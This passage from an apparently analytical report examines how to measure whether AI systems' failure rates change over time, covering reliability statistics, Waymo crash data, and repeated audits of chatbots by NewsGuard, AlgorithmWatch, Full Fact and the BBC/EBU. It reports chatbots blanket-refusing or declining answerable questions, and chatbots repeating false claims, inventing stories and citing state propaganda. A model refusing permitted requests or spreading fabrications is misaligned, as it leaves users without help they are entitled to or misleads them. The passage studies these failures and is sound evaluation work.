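After a run without failures, the chance of another equally long one is only 50%. Growth models, structural models and good engineering practice can each support stronger claims, especially when combined, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that these claims still fell too far short of ultra-high reliability targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding software, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

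Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Bishop and colleagues developed, adds evidence from design and verification without requiring a full prior distribution. The assessor commits only to a partial statement, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and reports the least favourable result. If $\theta$ is the prior confidence and the system runs for $n$ miles without failure, the confidence that its rate is at most $p$, where $p$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, is at least

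$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

The worst prior puts all the favourable probability at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, where a failure-free record is the weakest evidence against it. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 failures per million miles, $p$ at 1 and the prior confidence $\theta$ at 90%, it takes 2.7 million failure-free miles to reach 99% confidence. With $\theta$ at 50%, it takes 5.1 million, so the choice of $\theta$ needs a good justification.

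To use evidence from before an update, the assessor needs a further assumption about how the new version relates to the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses a "no-worse-than" assumption for a car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and will now be driven in spring and summer. The assessor believes, with a stated level of confidence, that the probability of failure per scenario has not increased. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite related work that applies improvement assumptions to the cars themselves as they evolve.

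A simple inequality shows what depends on this assumption. Let $C$ be the confidence that the old version's rate was at most $p$, and $\phi$ the confidence, given the same evidence, that the new version is no worse. Then

$$P(\text{new rate}\le p)\;\ge\;C+\phi-1.$$

If $C$ is 99% and $\phi$ is 95%, the guaranteed confidence in the new version is 94%. After ten updates, each with the same $\phi$, the confidence guaranteed by the original record is only 49%. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the published methods recover confidence by adding data from the new version. But a company that updates weekly could no longer rely on its old evidence after a few months unless it had very strong grounds for thinking that each update was harmless.

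Those grounds usually come from tests before release, which can miss a real decline, as the Claude Code episode showed. A company can check its own $\phi$ against its past updates. If three of the last 20 made the product worse, a $\phi$ of 95% is too high.

Another approach limits the damage while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe the "confidence bootstrapping" of Bishop and colleagues, in which a company deploys cars in stages, so that a small fleet can build up a record before a larger one relies on it. The company also makes predictions only over a limited future period, which allows more confidence in each prediction. By the formula $n/(n+m)$, a car with a clean record of $n$ miles has a 91% chance of staying clean for the next $m$ miles when $m$ is a tenth of $n$, and a 99% chance when $m$ is a hundredth of $n$.

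The old record also has to be detailed enough to reuse. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the logs show that it failed but not in which way, even an analysis meant to be cautious can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

An update can also introduce new types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next output will contain a type of failure not seen before. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs. If 12 types have each appeared once in 10,000 outputs, the estimate is 0.12%. The paper's bound stays valid however often a developer checks it, and Li, Hays and colleagues prove that the true chance cannot rise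 as testing continues. Their basic result assumes a fixed system and a fixed mix of tasks. An extension allows the test tasks to differ from those in deployment, but a new model could raise the chance again.

### Waymo's published crash rates

Driverless cars offer the best public data on a rare failure rate in an AI system that keeps changing. Waymo regularly publishes its mileage and crash rates, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026:

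| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

These rates pool every mile since driverless service began, across all software and hardware releases. Waymo says that smaller portions of the data would have less statistical power, and that it assesses each new release before deployment through a separate process. Pooling makes the rates slow to reflect recent changes. If the airbag-crash rate had doubled in the second quarter of 2026, the cumulative rate would have risen only from 0.30 to 0.36.

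Subtracting one edition of the data from the next gives rates for shorter periods. The editions through December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 list mileage and crash rates by city, and multiplying the two recovers the number of crashes. For the four cities in all three editions, the results are:

| Period | Miles (millions) | Airbag crashes | Rate (95% interval) | Injury crashes | Rate (95% interval) |
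|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through December 2025 | 170.7 | 48 | 0.28 (0.21–0.37) | 122 | 0.71 (0.59–0.85) |
| January–March 2026 | 44.5 | 17 | 0.38 (0.22–0.61) | 29 | 0.65 (0.44–0.94) |
| April–June 2026 | 47.5 | 13 | 0.27 (0.15–0.47) | 25 | 0.53 (0.34–0.78) |

The counts are approximate, since later editions may include corrections to earlier crashes. The June breakdown by crash type also has one fewer airbag crash than the city rates imply. The differences between the periods are not significant, with chi-square statistics of 1.3 for airbag crashes and 2.0 for injury crashes against a threshold of 5.99. But the airbag-crash rate in the latest quarter could plausibly be anywhere from half to 1.6 times the earlier rate, so the data are consistent with a stable rate and also with a large change in either direction.

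Serious-injury crashes are rarer still. The published rates imply three through December 2025 and none in the next 92 million miles. At the earlier rate, a stretch that long would have no such crashes about 20% of the time. The count of zero may also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash's status unknown until it obtains the police report.

The mix of driving changed too. Phoenix accounted for 40% of the miles through December but 24% in the latest quarter, while Los Angeles went from 22% to 32%. Los Angeles has the higher injury rate, so if each city's rate had stayed at its level through December, this shift alone would have raised the overall injury rate from 0.71 to 0.75. Other changes probably lowered it. Waymo weights its human benchmark by where its cars drive, and the San Francisco benchmark fell from 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in the December edition to 6.71 in the June one.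 Unless Waymo revised the underlying data, its newer miles there were in areas where people crash less.

A growing share of empty miles would also lower Waymo's injury rate without any improvement in driving, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passengers. Airbag crashes are a better measure here, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

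The evidence that Waymo crashes less than human drivers is much stronger than the evidence about whether its crash rate is stable. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers. By city, it ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). But this comparison also pools several years and many software versions. Waymo publishes the date of each crash, so anyone could test properly for a trend with the Laplace test if they also had its mileage by month and software release.

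### Incident counts without a denominator

For most AI systems, the public record contains only incidents. News databases collect reports of chatbot harms, and legal researchers list court cases in which lawyers cited decisions that a chatbot had invented. The number of entries in such a list is roughly

$$\text{entries}=\text{uses}\times\text{failure rate}\times\text{share of failures that get reported}.$$

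Suppose a list records 100 cases one year and 400 the next. The failure rate quadrupled if use and reporting stayed the same, but it fell by a third if use tripled and people became twice as likely to notice and report a case. The list alone doesn't show which happened. A constant yearly count doesn't show that the failure rate is stable either, because use may have grown while the rate fell, or a volunteer may have had time to add only so many cases a month.

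Mandatory incident reports are not enough to calculate a failure rate unless companies also report how much the system is used. US regulators have required driverless-car companies to report crashes since 2021, but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues judged 89 crashes involving Waymo vehicles and 50 involving Cruise vehicles serious enough for a police report. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can calculate which company had the higher crash rate. The raw reports were also a poor count of crashes, because the 1,692 records covered only 977 separate incidents. The researchers excluded about a quarter of those incidents, for reasons such as a human driving the car, and judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough for a police report.

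A change in reporting rules can look like a change in safety. Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any property damage. After that, they generally had to report crashes without injuries only if the damage exceeded $1,000, with exceptions such as single-vehicle crashes and those in which the driverless car hit something. Someone who plotted the reports by month without knowing this could mistake the missing minor crashes for better driving. Waymo (2025) said in its release notes that it would stop comparing its overall rate of property-damage and injury crashes with the human benchmark because no human data follow the new rule.

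## Repeated audits of public chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Companies rarely publish what people ask their chatbots, so auditors of public chatbots know even less about actual use than researchers who study Waymo's crashes. The auditors write their own questions, put them to the chatbots and grade the answers. A few organisations have done this repeatedly since 2023, and some have concluded that chatbots are getting worse or not improving.

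### Bing Chat in 2023

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics wrote 3,515 prompts for their audit of Bing Chat, but CAPTCHAs and a frequently changing interface limited them to 867. They ran these between late August and early October and collected 5,759 conversations. The 31% error rate is based on the 1,374 conversations they coded. Thirteen people shared the coding, and a second coder looked at an answer only if the first could not decide.

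The claim that the probability of an error remained constant rests mainly on one chart. It plots the shares of accurate, evasive and wrong answers to general questions that the auditors asked every day, such as who was running and what the polls showed. The chart covers 21 August to 11 September, which leaves out the last three weeks of the audit. It includes no statistical test or interval. The auditors wanted to know whether answers improved as the elections approached and more information became available. In the body of their report, they describe "little improvement", a weaker claim than a constant rate.

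The auditors could have missed a fairly large change. If all 1,374 coded answers were independent and split evenly into an earlier and a later half, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates would be about ±5 percentage points. The daily series contains fewer answers, although asking the same questions every day would have recovered some precision. Individual questions provide much less evidence. The auditors asked 27 times in German who would join the Swiss government, and 13 answers contained errors, which is compatible with a true error rate from 31% to 66%. The prompts and labels are public, so anyone could still run a proper test for a trend.

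Before the elections in early October, the auditors sent Microsoft six prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers. In November the auditors tried the six prompts again, at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen.

The chatbot's answers had improved on three topics. It gave correct poll figures for Bavaria in two answers, and it correctly described a scandal about an antisemitic leaflet involving the Bavarian politician Hubert Aiwanger. It also stopped recommending extremist channels on Telegram, apparently because it now refused all such requests. It gave the same English refusal to German prompts three times. Errors continued on two other topics. The chatbot still got Swiss candidates and their cantons wrong, and it invented a story in two of three attempts when asked about corruption allegations against a politician.

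These samples are too small to measure a failure rate, but they provide some evidence. In the main audit, the chatbot answered a similar question about Bavarian polls correctly three times out of 12. At that rate, it would give two correct answers in a row about 6% of the time. The auditors' summary that "little had changed" is therefore harsher than their results, at least for the topics they reported.

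When the auditors asked about Aiwanger using prompts they had withheld from Microsoft, the chatbot declined to discuss him and pointed to news sources, rather than repeating its old error or giving the corrected answer. The audit itself had affected the material that the chatbot searched. When it answered the question about corruption allegations, it repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing Chat's errors among its sources.

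### NewsGuard's waves since 2024

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs the longest of these audits. For each wave, according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims that are spreading online and give every chatbot three prompts about each claim, or 30 in total. One prompt is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one is written to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. An answer counts as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as a non-response if the chatbot declines to judge, and as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a caveat.

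NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports the best-known result, that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same period. NewsGuard's press release (2025) adds the two rates together into a broader failure rate, which fell from 49% to 35%.

The change measured between two months depends heavily on which months are compared. In the first wave, in July 2024, NewsGuard found 90 false answers among 300, or 30%, as covered in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at 20%. If NewsGuard had compared these two months, it would have reported that the rate of false claims had fallen by a third.

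Nine of the waves give this series:

| Wave | Chatbots | False claims | Non-responses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30.0% | 29.3% | 59.3% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
| October 2024 | 10 | 24.7% | 21.7% | 46.3% |
| November 2024 | 10 | 26.7% | 17.7% | 44.3% |
| December 2024 | 10 | 40.3% | 21.7% | 62.0% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 40.0% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
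| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| January 2026 | 11 | over 28% | – | – |

Two other waves don't belong in this series because NewsGuard changed the population of questions. *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) covers seven languages, with failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) tested only claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, and reported a combined failure rate of 24%. A plot of every headline rate would show a sharp improvement between these two waves that may come entirely from the change in questions.

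### The direction depends on the failure rule

As chatbots refused fewer prompts between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose by 17 points, and the share that debunked one rose by 14, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that companies had made their chatbots answer more prompts and given them web access. These changes made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts and more likely to spread misinformation on others.

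Whether the failure rate rose or fell depends on how the evaluator treats refusals, as it did for Bing Chat. A third option is to leave them out and count false claims only among the answers that took a position. The last column of the table fits a straight line to the eight waves from July 2024 to August 2025. The intervals use the scatter of the waves around that line, so they allow for more variation than sampling noise alone:

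| Failure rule | August 2024 | August 2025 | Slope over eight waves, in points a month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims among all answers | 18% | 35% | +0.2 (−1.2 to +1.6) |
| False claims among answers that took a position | 26% | 35% | −0.5 (−2.3 to +1.2) |
| False claims and non-responses | 49% | 35% | −1.8 (−3.3 to −0.4) |

If only false claims count as failures, the trend is undetermined. The true rate could have fallen by 15 points over the 13 months or risen by 21. If non-responses also count, the chatbots improved. Neither way of counting supports a verdict of "worsening", although the near doubling made the headlines. There were only eight waves, unevenly spaced, and results from other months could shift all three slopes.

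There is a reasonable case for concentrating on false claims rather than non-answers, because voters may act on a false answer but can look elsewhere if they get none. However, an evaluator should choose which responses to count as failures before seeing the trend, or publish the results under each counting rule.

### Three hundred answers about ten claims

One of the largest month-to-month jumps came at the end of 2024. NewsGuard's *October 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) reported a false-claim rate of 24.67%, and the November edition reported 26.67%. The rate rose to 40.33% in the December edition, and NewsGuard described a strong decline in performance.

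This is a rise from 80 in 300 answers to 121 in 300. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points, and chance would almost never produce a rise of 13.7 points, or 3.6 standard errors. But each wave tests only ten claims, with 30 answers about each. Most chatbots repeat some false claims and almost none repeat others, so the result depends on which ten the analysts pick.

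If the correlation between answers about the same claim is 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, and 300 answers are about as informative as 44 independent ones. The standard error of the difference grows to 9.9 points, so the December jump falls to 1.4 standard errors. The rise from 18% to 35% between the two Augusts is 1.8 standard errors instead of 4.8, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

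The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but it is roughly consistent with the series. Across the eight waves up to August 2025, the variance of the false-claim rate was about eight times what independent answers would produce. If the choice of claims explained all the extra variation, the correlation would be about 0.25. Real changes in the chatbots probably explain some of it, so the true correlation may be lower. NewsGuard could estimate the correlation directly from the results for each claim.

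The evidence for the decline in non-responses is stronger. Even with the same design effect, a fall from 31% to zero is about four standard errors, and the rate had already fallen to 11.5% in June and 5% in July 2025. The chatbots almost certainly became more willing to answer, but it is much less certain that they also became worse at recognising false claims.

NewsGuard could get more precise results from the same number of answers by testing more claims. If it tested 30 claims and gave each chatbot one prompt per claim, the 300 answers would have a design effect of 2.8, and the standard error of a change between waves would fall from 9.9 to 6.4 points. To keep the test equally hard, the analysts would have to use each of the three prompt styles for a third of the claims.

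### New claims in every wave

The monitor has to use a new sample of false claims in each wave because it tests how chatbots handle claims that are still spreading. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that anyone who repeats its tests weeks later will probably get different answers. By then, reliable reports and fact checks have appeared, and chatbots cite them. A fixed panel of claims therefore can't make the waves comparable, since the claims would get easier over time even if the chatbots never changed.

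The difficulty of fresh claims depends on the month's news. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, blame the 40% combined failure rate of June 2025 on a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. Reliable information was scarce, and even established newspapers repeated the claim that a Chinese military plane had secretly flown to Iran, as did six of the 11 chatbots. In July the combined rate fell to 25%. If the news can explain June's high rate, it might also explain part of the 35% rate in August, which NewsGuard attributes to a lasting change in how chatbots work.

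NewsGuard's analysts asked about the Chinese plane six days after the claim first appeared. More corrections would have been available later, so the interval between a claim's appearance and the test affects the failure rate. Evaluators should keep that interval the same in every wave. Recording how many reliable corrections were online on the day of the test would also help show whether the failure rate rose because that month's claims were harder or because the chatbot got worse.

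### Single chatbots and the waves of 2026

The August 2025 report was the first to publish a rate for each named chatbot. The technology news site The Decoder lists the rates, which range from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's Pi. It notes that Mistral's chatbot did not improve, repeating false claims in 36.67% of its answers in both years.

That figure is 11 answers out of 30. If the answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly have been between 22% and 54% in each year, and the uncertainty is greater because the answers covered only ten claims. The exact match between the two years is weak evidence that the rate was stable. A chatbot whose true rate stayed at 36.67% would repeat its earlier count about one time in nine, compared with about one time in 17 if its true rate had risen from 30% to 43%. With ten chatbots in the test, one such match is unsurprising.

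The change at Perplexity, an AI search company, was much larger. Its chatbot debunked every false claim it was tested on in August 2024, but a year later it repeated false claims in 46.67% of its answers. Although this was the largest change among ten chatbots and the two audits tested different claims, it is probably too large to be due to chance alone. It also doesn't fit the explanation that chatbots began giving wrong answers where they had previously refused to answer, because Perplexity's chatbot had no refusals in August 2024.

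The monitor became quarterly in 2026. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots, including DeepSeek, which was not among the ten chatbots tested in August 2025. With the same assumed correlation, this rate is 0.7 standard errors below the August 2025 rate and 1.1 above the August 2024 rate, so it is compatible with a rate that never changed. The public summary of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists the chatbots and the number of claims but gives no rate.

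Chatbots appeared to do better in a more recent test. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots, which debunked the false claims about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The implied failure rate of about 25% can't simply be added to the series, because the test differed from the earlier audits. It was easier because it had no prompts designed to produce misinformation, and because its 15 claims had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so corrections of some of them had been available for months. However, NPR scored the answers by its own rules and counted muddled answers as failures, which would have made the test stricter.

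The NPR test would be hard to repeat usefully with the same 30 questions, because any improvement might be confined to them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, the company's Bing search engine stopped producing an AI summary for them. Google said that some of the responses had already been updated, and objected that the queries were rare and unlike normal use.

The failure rate of AI summaries in search engines also depends on whether it is calculated over all queries or only those that produce a summary. Google showed summaries for 27 of the 30 queries, and Bing for fewer than half. A company can therefore reduce the number of wrong summaries by showing fewer summaries. The failure rate among the summaries that still appear may not improve, and may even rise if the removed summaries were mostly correct.

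### Full Fact's daily questions

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact took the opposite approach to NewsGuard's. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

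Daily repetition makes this design good at detecting and dating changes. Suppose the system is as inconsistent as the one in the earlier examples, with an average variance within a question of 0.063. If each question is asked once a day and the answers are independent, the difference in failure rate between the first five weeks and the last five has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. A lasting rise of four points on these questions would be easy to detect, and a change-point test could narrow down when it happened.

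The same data are much less informative about questions that Full Fact did not ask. If difficulty varies as much as in the earlier examples, a failure rate measured on 22 questions estimates the rate for similar questions in general with a 95% interval of about ±16 points. Running the test for ten more weeks would hardly narrow that interval.

Full Fact describes its first results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. One model stopped giving a coherent answer to a question.

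Full Fact uses "consistency" to mean giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of a question. An inconsistent chatbot can still have a stable failure rate. A perfectly consistent chatbot starts to fail on the day the government changes the relevant rule, because its answer stays the same. Full Fact's title describes a change from one day to the next, but finding out whether wrong answers are becoming more common requires testing over many days.

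### Before and after a fact check

In a second project, Full Fact (2026) tested how chatbots respond to corrections by asking several models the same question before and after it published each fact check. Most of the questions were about fake or mislabelled images and videos. Over five months, it found 39 major errors. For example, several models said that an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from NASA's Artemis II mission, was real.

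The list of errors made after publication is much shorter. Six repeat an earlier mistake by the same model. In a seventh case, Grok first attributed an invented remark about the United Kingdom to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and later denied instead that he was the mayor.

Some of the earlier errors would have disappeared by chance, even without a published correction, because a model that gets a question wrong half the time will get it right on about half of its second attempts. But chance would also turn some right answers into wrong ones, and none of the later errors came from a model that had previously answered that question correctly. If Full Fact asked every model every question again, this imbalance is good evidence that the answers improved after publication.

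It is weaker evidence that Full Fact's articles caused the improvement. Other news organisations may have corrected the same claims in the meantime, and the companies may have updated their models. Full Fact could test whether its articles were the cause by also repeating questions about similar claims it had not yet checked.

The improvement supports NewsGuard's point that chatbots handle a claim better as it ages. It also means that a chatbot has at least two failure rates for news, one for claims that nobody has checked and one for claims with a published correction, and these can change independently. If fact-checkers became slower, for example, users would encounter more unchecked claims, and the overall failure rate would rise even if neither separate rate changed.

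Full Fact tested the models through their APIs, which can differ from the chatbots the public uses. OpenAI and Google objected to the analysis. The count of 39 errors also has no denominator, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

### The BBC and EBU rounds

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, have studied a wider range of problems in how AI assistants handle the news. The BBC published the first round in February 2025 and found significant issues in about half the answers, according to Tech.co's *Half of AI Answers About News Contain ‘Significant Issues’*. It also suggested that even the AI companies might not know how often their systems err, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*.

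The second round, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, came out in October 2025. For this study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Its aims included finding out whether the results had improved since the BBC's study and whether the problems were isolated or systemic. The EBU concluded that AI assistants routinely misrepresent the news, whatever the language, country or platform.

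The second round is much better evidence about how widespread the problem is than about whether it has changed. The study expanded from one broadcaster to 22 between rounds, which changed both the mix of questions and the people who graded the answers. The overall failure rate can then rise even if the chatbots have improved. Suppose the failure rate fell from 50% to 40% in English and stayed at 55% in the other 13 languages. If the first round was entirely in English and the second divided its questions equally among the 14 languages, the overall rate would rise from 50% to 54%.

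Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news. The audit found substantial disparities between regions, and found that small flaws in a prompt could badly affect the answers. Adding a country or having a new team write the questions could therefore change the failure rate considerably.

The fairest comparison would use only questions that the BBC asked in both rounds or chose by the same rule, and would have the same graders score a mixture of old and new answers. The broadcasters could still do this if they have kept the answers from the first round. Future rounds could keep a common set of questions for each country and report the change in each country, so that the EBU could add broadcasters and still compare results across rounds.

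The audits compare as follows on four features that affect how far a trend can be trusted:

| Audit | Same questions | Same grader | Known versions | Interval reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, Bing Chat | Yes, in the daily series | Shared among 13 coders, usually one per answer | No | No |
| NewsGuard, monthly and later quarterly | No, new claims in each wave | In-house analysts with fixed categories | For ChatGPT only | Not in the public summaries |
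| Full Fact, daily questions | Yes, for ten weeks | In-house team, by hand | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| Full Fact, before and after fact checks | Yes, within each pair | In-house team | For Gemini at least | No, a count of errors |
| BBC and EBU, two rounds | Changed mix of countries and languages | No, many more broadcasters in the second round | Products named without versions | Not in the summary |

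## Separating model, corpus and question effects

The repeated audits tested whole products, so it is hard to tell from their results which part of a product changed the rate. In late April 2026, NewsGuard asked the free version of Anthropic's Claude about ten false claims from Russian outlets and influence campaigns. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated a claim in three of 20 answers to typical users' prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven audits over the previous year, Claude had cited such media in 4% of comparable answers.

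Several things could have caused the rise. Marchl and colleagues mention speculation that Anthropic had cut the computation used for each answer, and they asked an expert whether pro-Kremlin sites had saturated search results. The ten claims were also new and may have been harder than earlier ones. The rise could also be due to chance. At a true rate of 4%, three or more such answers in 20 would occur about one time in 23 if the answers were independent, and more often in practice because each claim supplied two of the 20 answers.

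### A two-by-two experiment

To separate the model from the corpus, an evaluator can run both versions of the model on both versions of the corpus, with the same questions and the same grader:

| Failure rate | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 26% |
| New model | 14% | 20% |

The public failure rate stayed at 20% when users moved from the old model and corpus to the new ones. The other two cells show that the new model lowers the rate by six points with either corpus, while the new corpus raises it by six points with either model. A company that saw only the public rate might decide that the new model was useless and withdraw it, which would raise the rate to 26%.

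In this example the two effects simply add up. When they don't, the difference is called an interaction. If $F_{mc}$ is the failure rate with model $m$ and corpus $c$, and 0 means old and 1 means new, the interaction is

$$I=F_{11}-F_{10}-F_{01}+F_{00}.$$

Here $I = 20-14-26+20=0$. Suppose instead that the new model fails 23% of the time on the new corpus, so that $I$ is 3 points. The model update then lowers the failure rate by six points on the old pages but by only three on the new ones, perhaps because the new model relies more heavily on recent pages. An evaluator can report both figures or average them, which attributes −4.5 points to the model and +7.5 to the corpus. The three-point reduction is the relevant figure for deciding whether to keep the update, because users now get the new corpus.

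Interactions are harder to detect than simple differences. With 500 questions per cell, failure rates near 20% and a correlation of 0.7 between results on the same question, the standard error is 1.4 points for a difference between two cells and 2.0 points for the interaction. Having an 80% chance of detecting a three-point interaction would require about 1,700 questions per cell.

Often the evaluator can't run one of the cells. An auditor who kept no copies of the old web pages can't test the new model on them, but may still be able to run the old model on today's web. The available failure rates are then 20% for the old model on the old pages, 26% for the old model on the current web, and 20% for the new model on the current web. The change in the corpus raised the old model's failure rate by six points, and the new model does six points better on the current web, but the auditor can't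 tell whether it was already better on the old pages. If the missing rate were 14%, the new model would be six points better on both corpora and there would be no interaction. If it were 20%, the update would have made no difference until the corpus changed. If the company has also retired the old model, only the two public rates remain, and the model and corpus effects can't be separated.

### Holding each part still

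| Method | What it holds still | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a fixed snapshot by name | The model's weights | Through an API, until the company retires the snapshot |
| Giving stored pages to the current model | The pages behind each answer | If they can find out which pages the system read |
| Searching a frozen corpus | The documents and the search engine | Through an API, with their own search tool |
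| Asking a fixed panel of questions | The questions | Yes |
| Keeping some traffic on the old version | Everything except the version | No |

Outsiders can rarely keep the model fixed when testing a public chatbot. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its web interface, they could record only the visible model name and the time.

An old snapshot is the right tool for measuring the effect of the corpus, even though its failure rate is a poor guide to the current product's. The British think tank Demos asked five models about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. OpenAI objected that the model tested was retired and had been available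 only through the API. That is a fair objection to using the figure to estimate ChatGPT's failure rate. But if Demos had asked the same snapshot the same questions a year apart, any change in the answers would have pointed to a change in the web rather than in the model's weights.

Replaying stored pages requires knowing what the system read, and companies differ in how much they reveal. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that OpenAI's API returns both the search queries and a ranked list of the pages retrieved, while Google's returns the queries and the pages used, without a ranking. An auditor who downloads a cited page after reading the answer may also store a newer version than the one the system read. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services on 90 public pages and found that only Anthropic's replies gave the time of retrieval and the text received.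 In 65% of the cases checked, Anthropic had fetched the page more than an hour before the question.

The order of the pages also matters. Chen and Koudas gave models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. OpenAI's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, while Google's model showed no such effect. A replay should keep the original order or average the results over several orders.

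A replay also leaves the new model's searching untested, because it supplies the pages the old model found. The new model might have written better queries and found better pages. A frozen corpus with a working search tool tests both how a model searches and how it uses what it finds. *DRBench Pro* (2026) does this with a copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026, turning off each model's own web search and keeping the search tool, workflow and budget the same. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses a fixed, human-checked collection that includes both useful and misleading documents.

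Both of these benchmarks vary the model and keep the corpus fixed. *Still Fresh?* (2026) instead compares dated copies of a corpus, using questions about LangChain, a software library. In the October 2025 copy, 202 of the 203 questions still had documents that supported an answer, and the ranking of retrieval systems had hardly changed. The ranking could have stayed the same even if every system failed more often. The corpus also covered competing projects, which had taken over much of the code that LangChain dropped and so could still support answers, but questions about the news have no such backup.

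The company can run the cleanest comparison by randomly assigning 5% of users to the old version for a few weeks after an update. Both groups ask about the same events on the same days, so a difference in their failure rates comes from the version. With 2,000 graded answers from each group and failure rates near 20%, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points. If the update also replaced the search engine, the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. Keeping users on an old version is hard to justify when the update fixes a dangerous fault.

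### Splitting off the question mix

When the mix of questions changes, an evaluator can calculate its contribution without running the system again. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955, and economists know a regression version as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. If the share of question type $k$ goes from $w_k$ to $w'_k$ and its failure rate from $p_k$ to $p'_k$, the change in the overall rate is

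$$F'-F=\underbrace{\sum_k (w'_k-w_k)\,\frac{p_k+p'_k}{2}}_{\text{question mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_k (p'_k-p_k)\,\frac{w_k+w'_k}{2}}_{\text{within types}}.$$

Real failure rates can differ a lot between types. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Each type made up a third of the questions. Suppose that citing such a source counts as a failure, and that a second, invented wave has more neutral questions:

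| Question type | Share, first wave | Failure rate, first wave | Share, second wave | Failure rate, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 33.3% | 11% | 60% | 13% |
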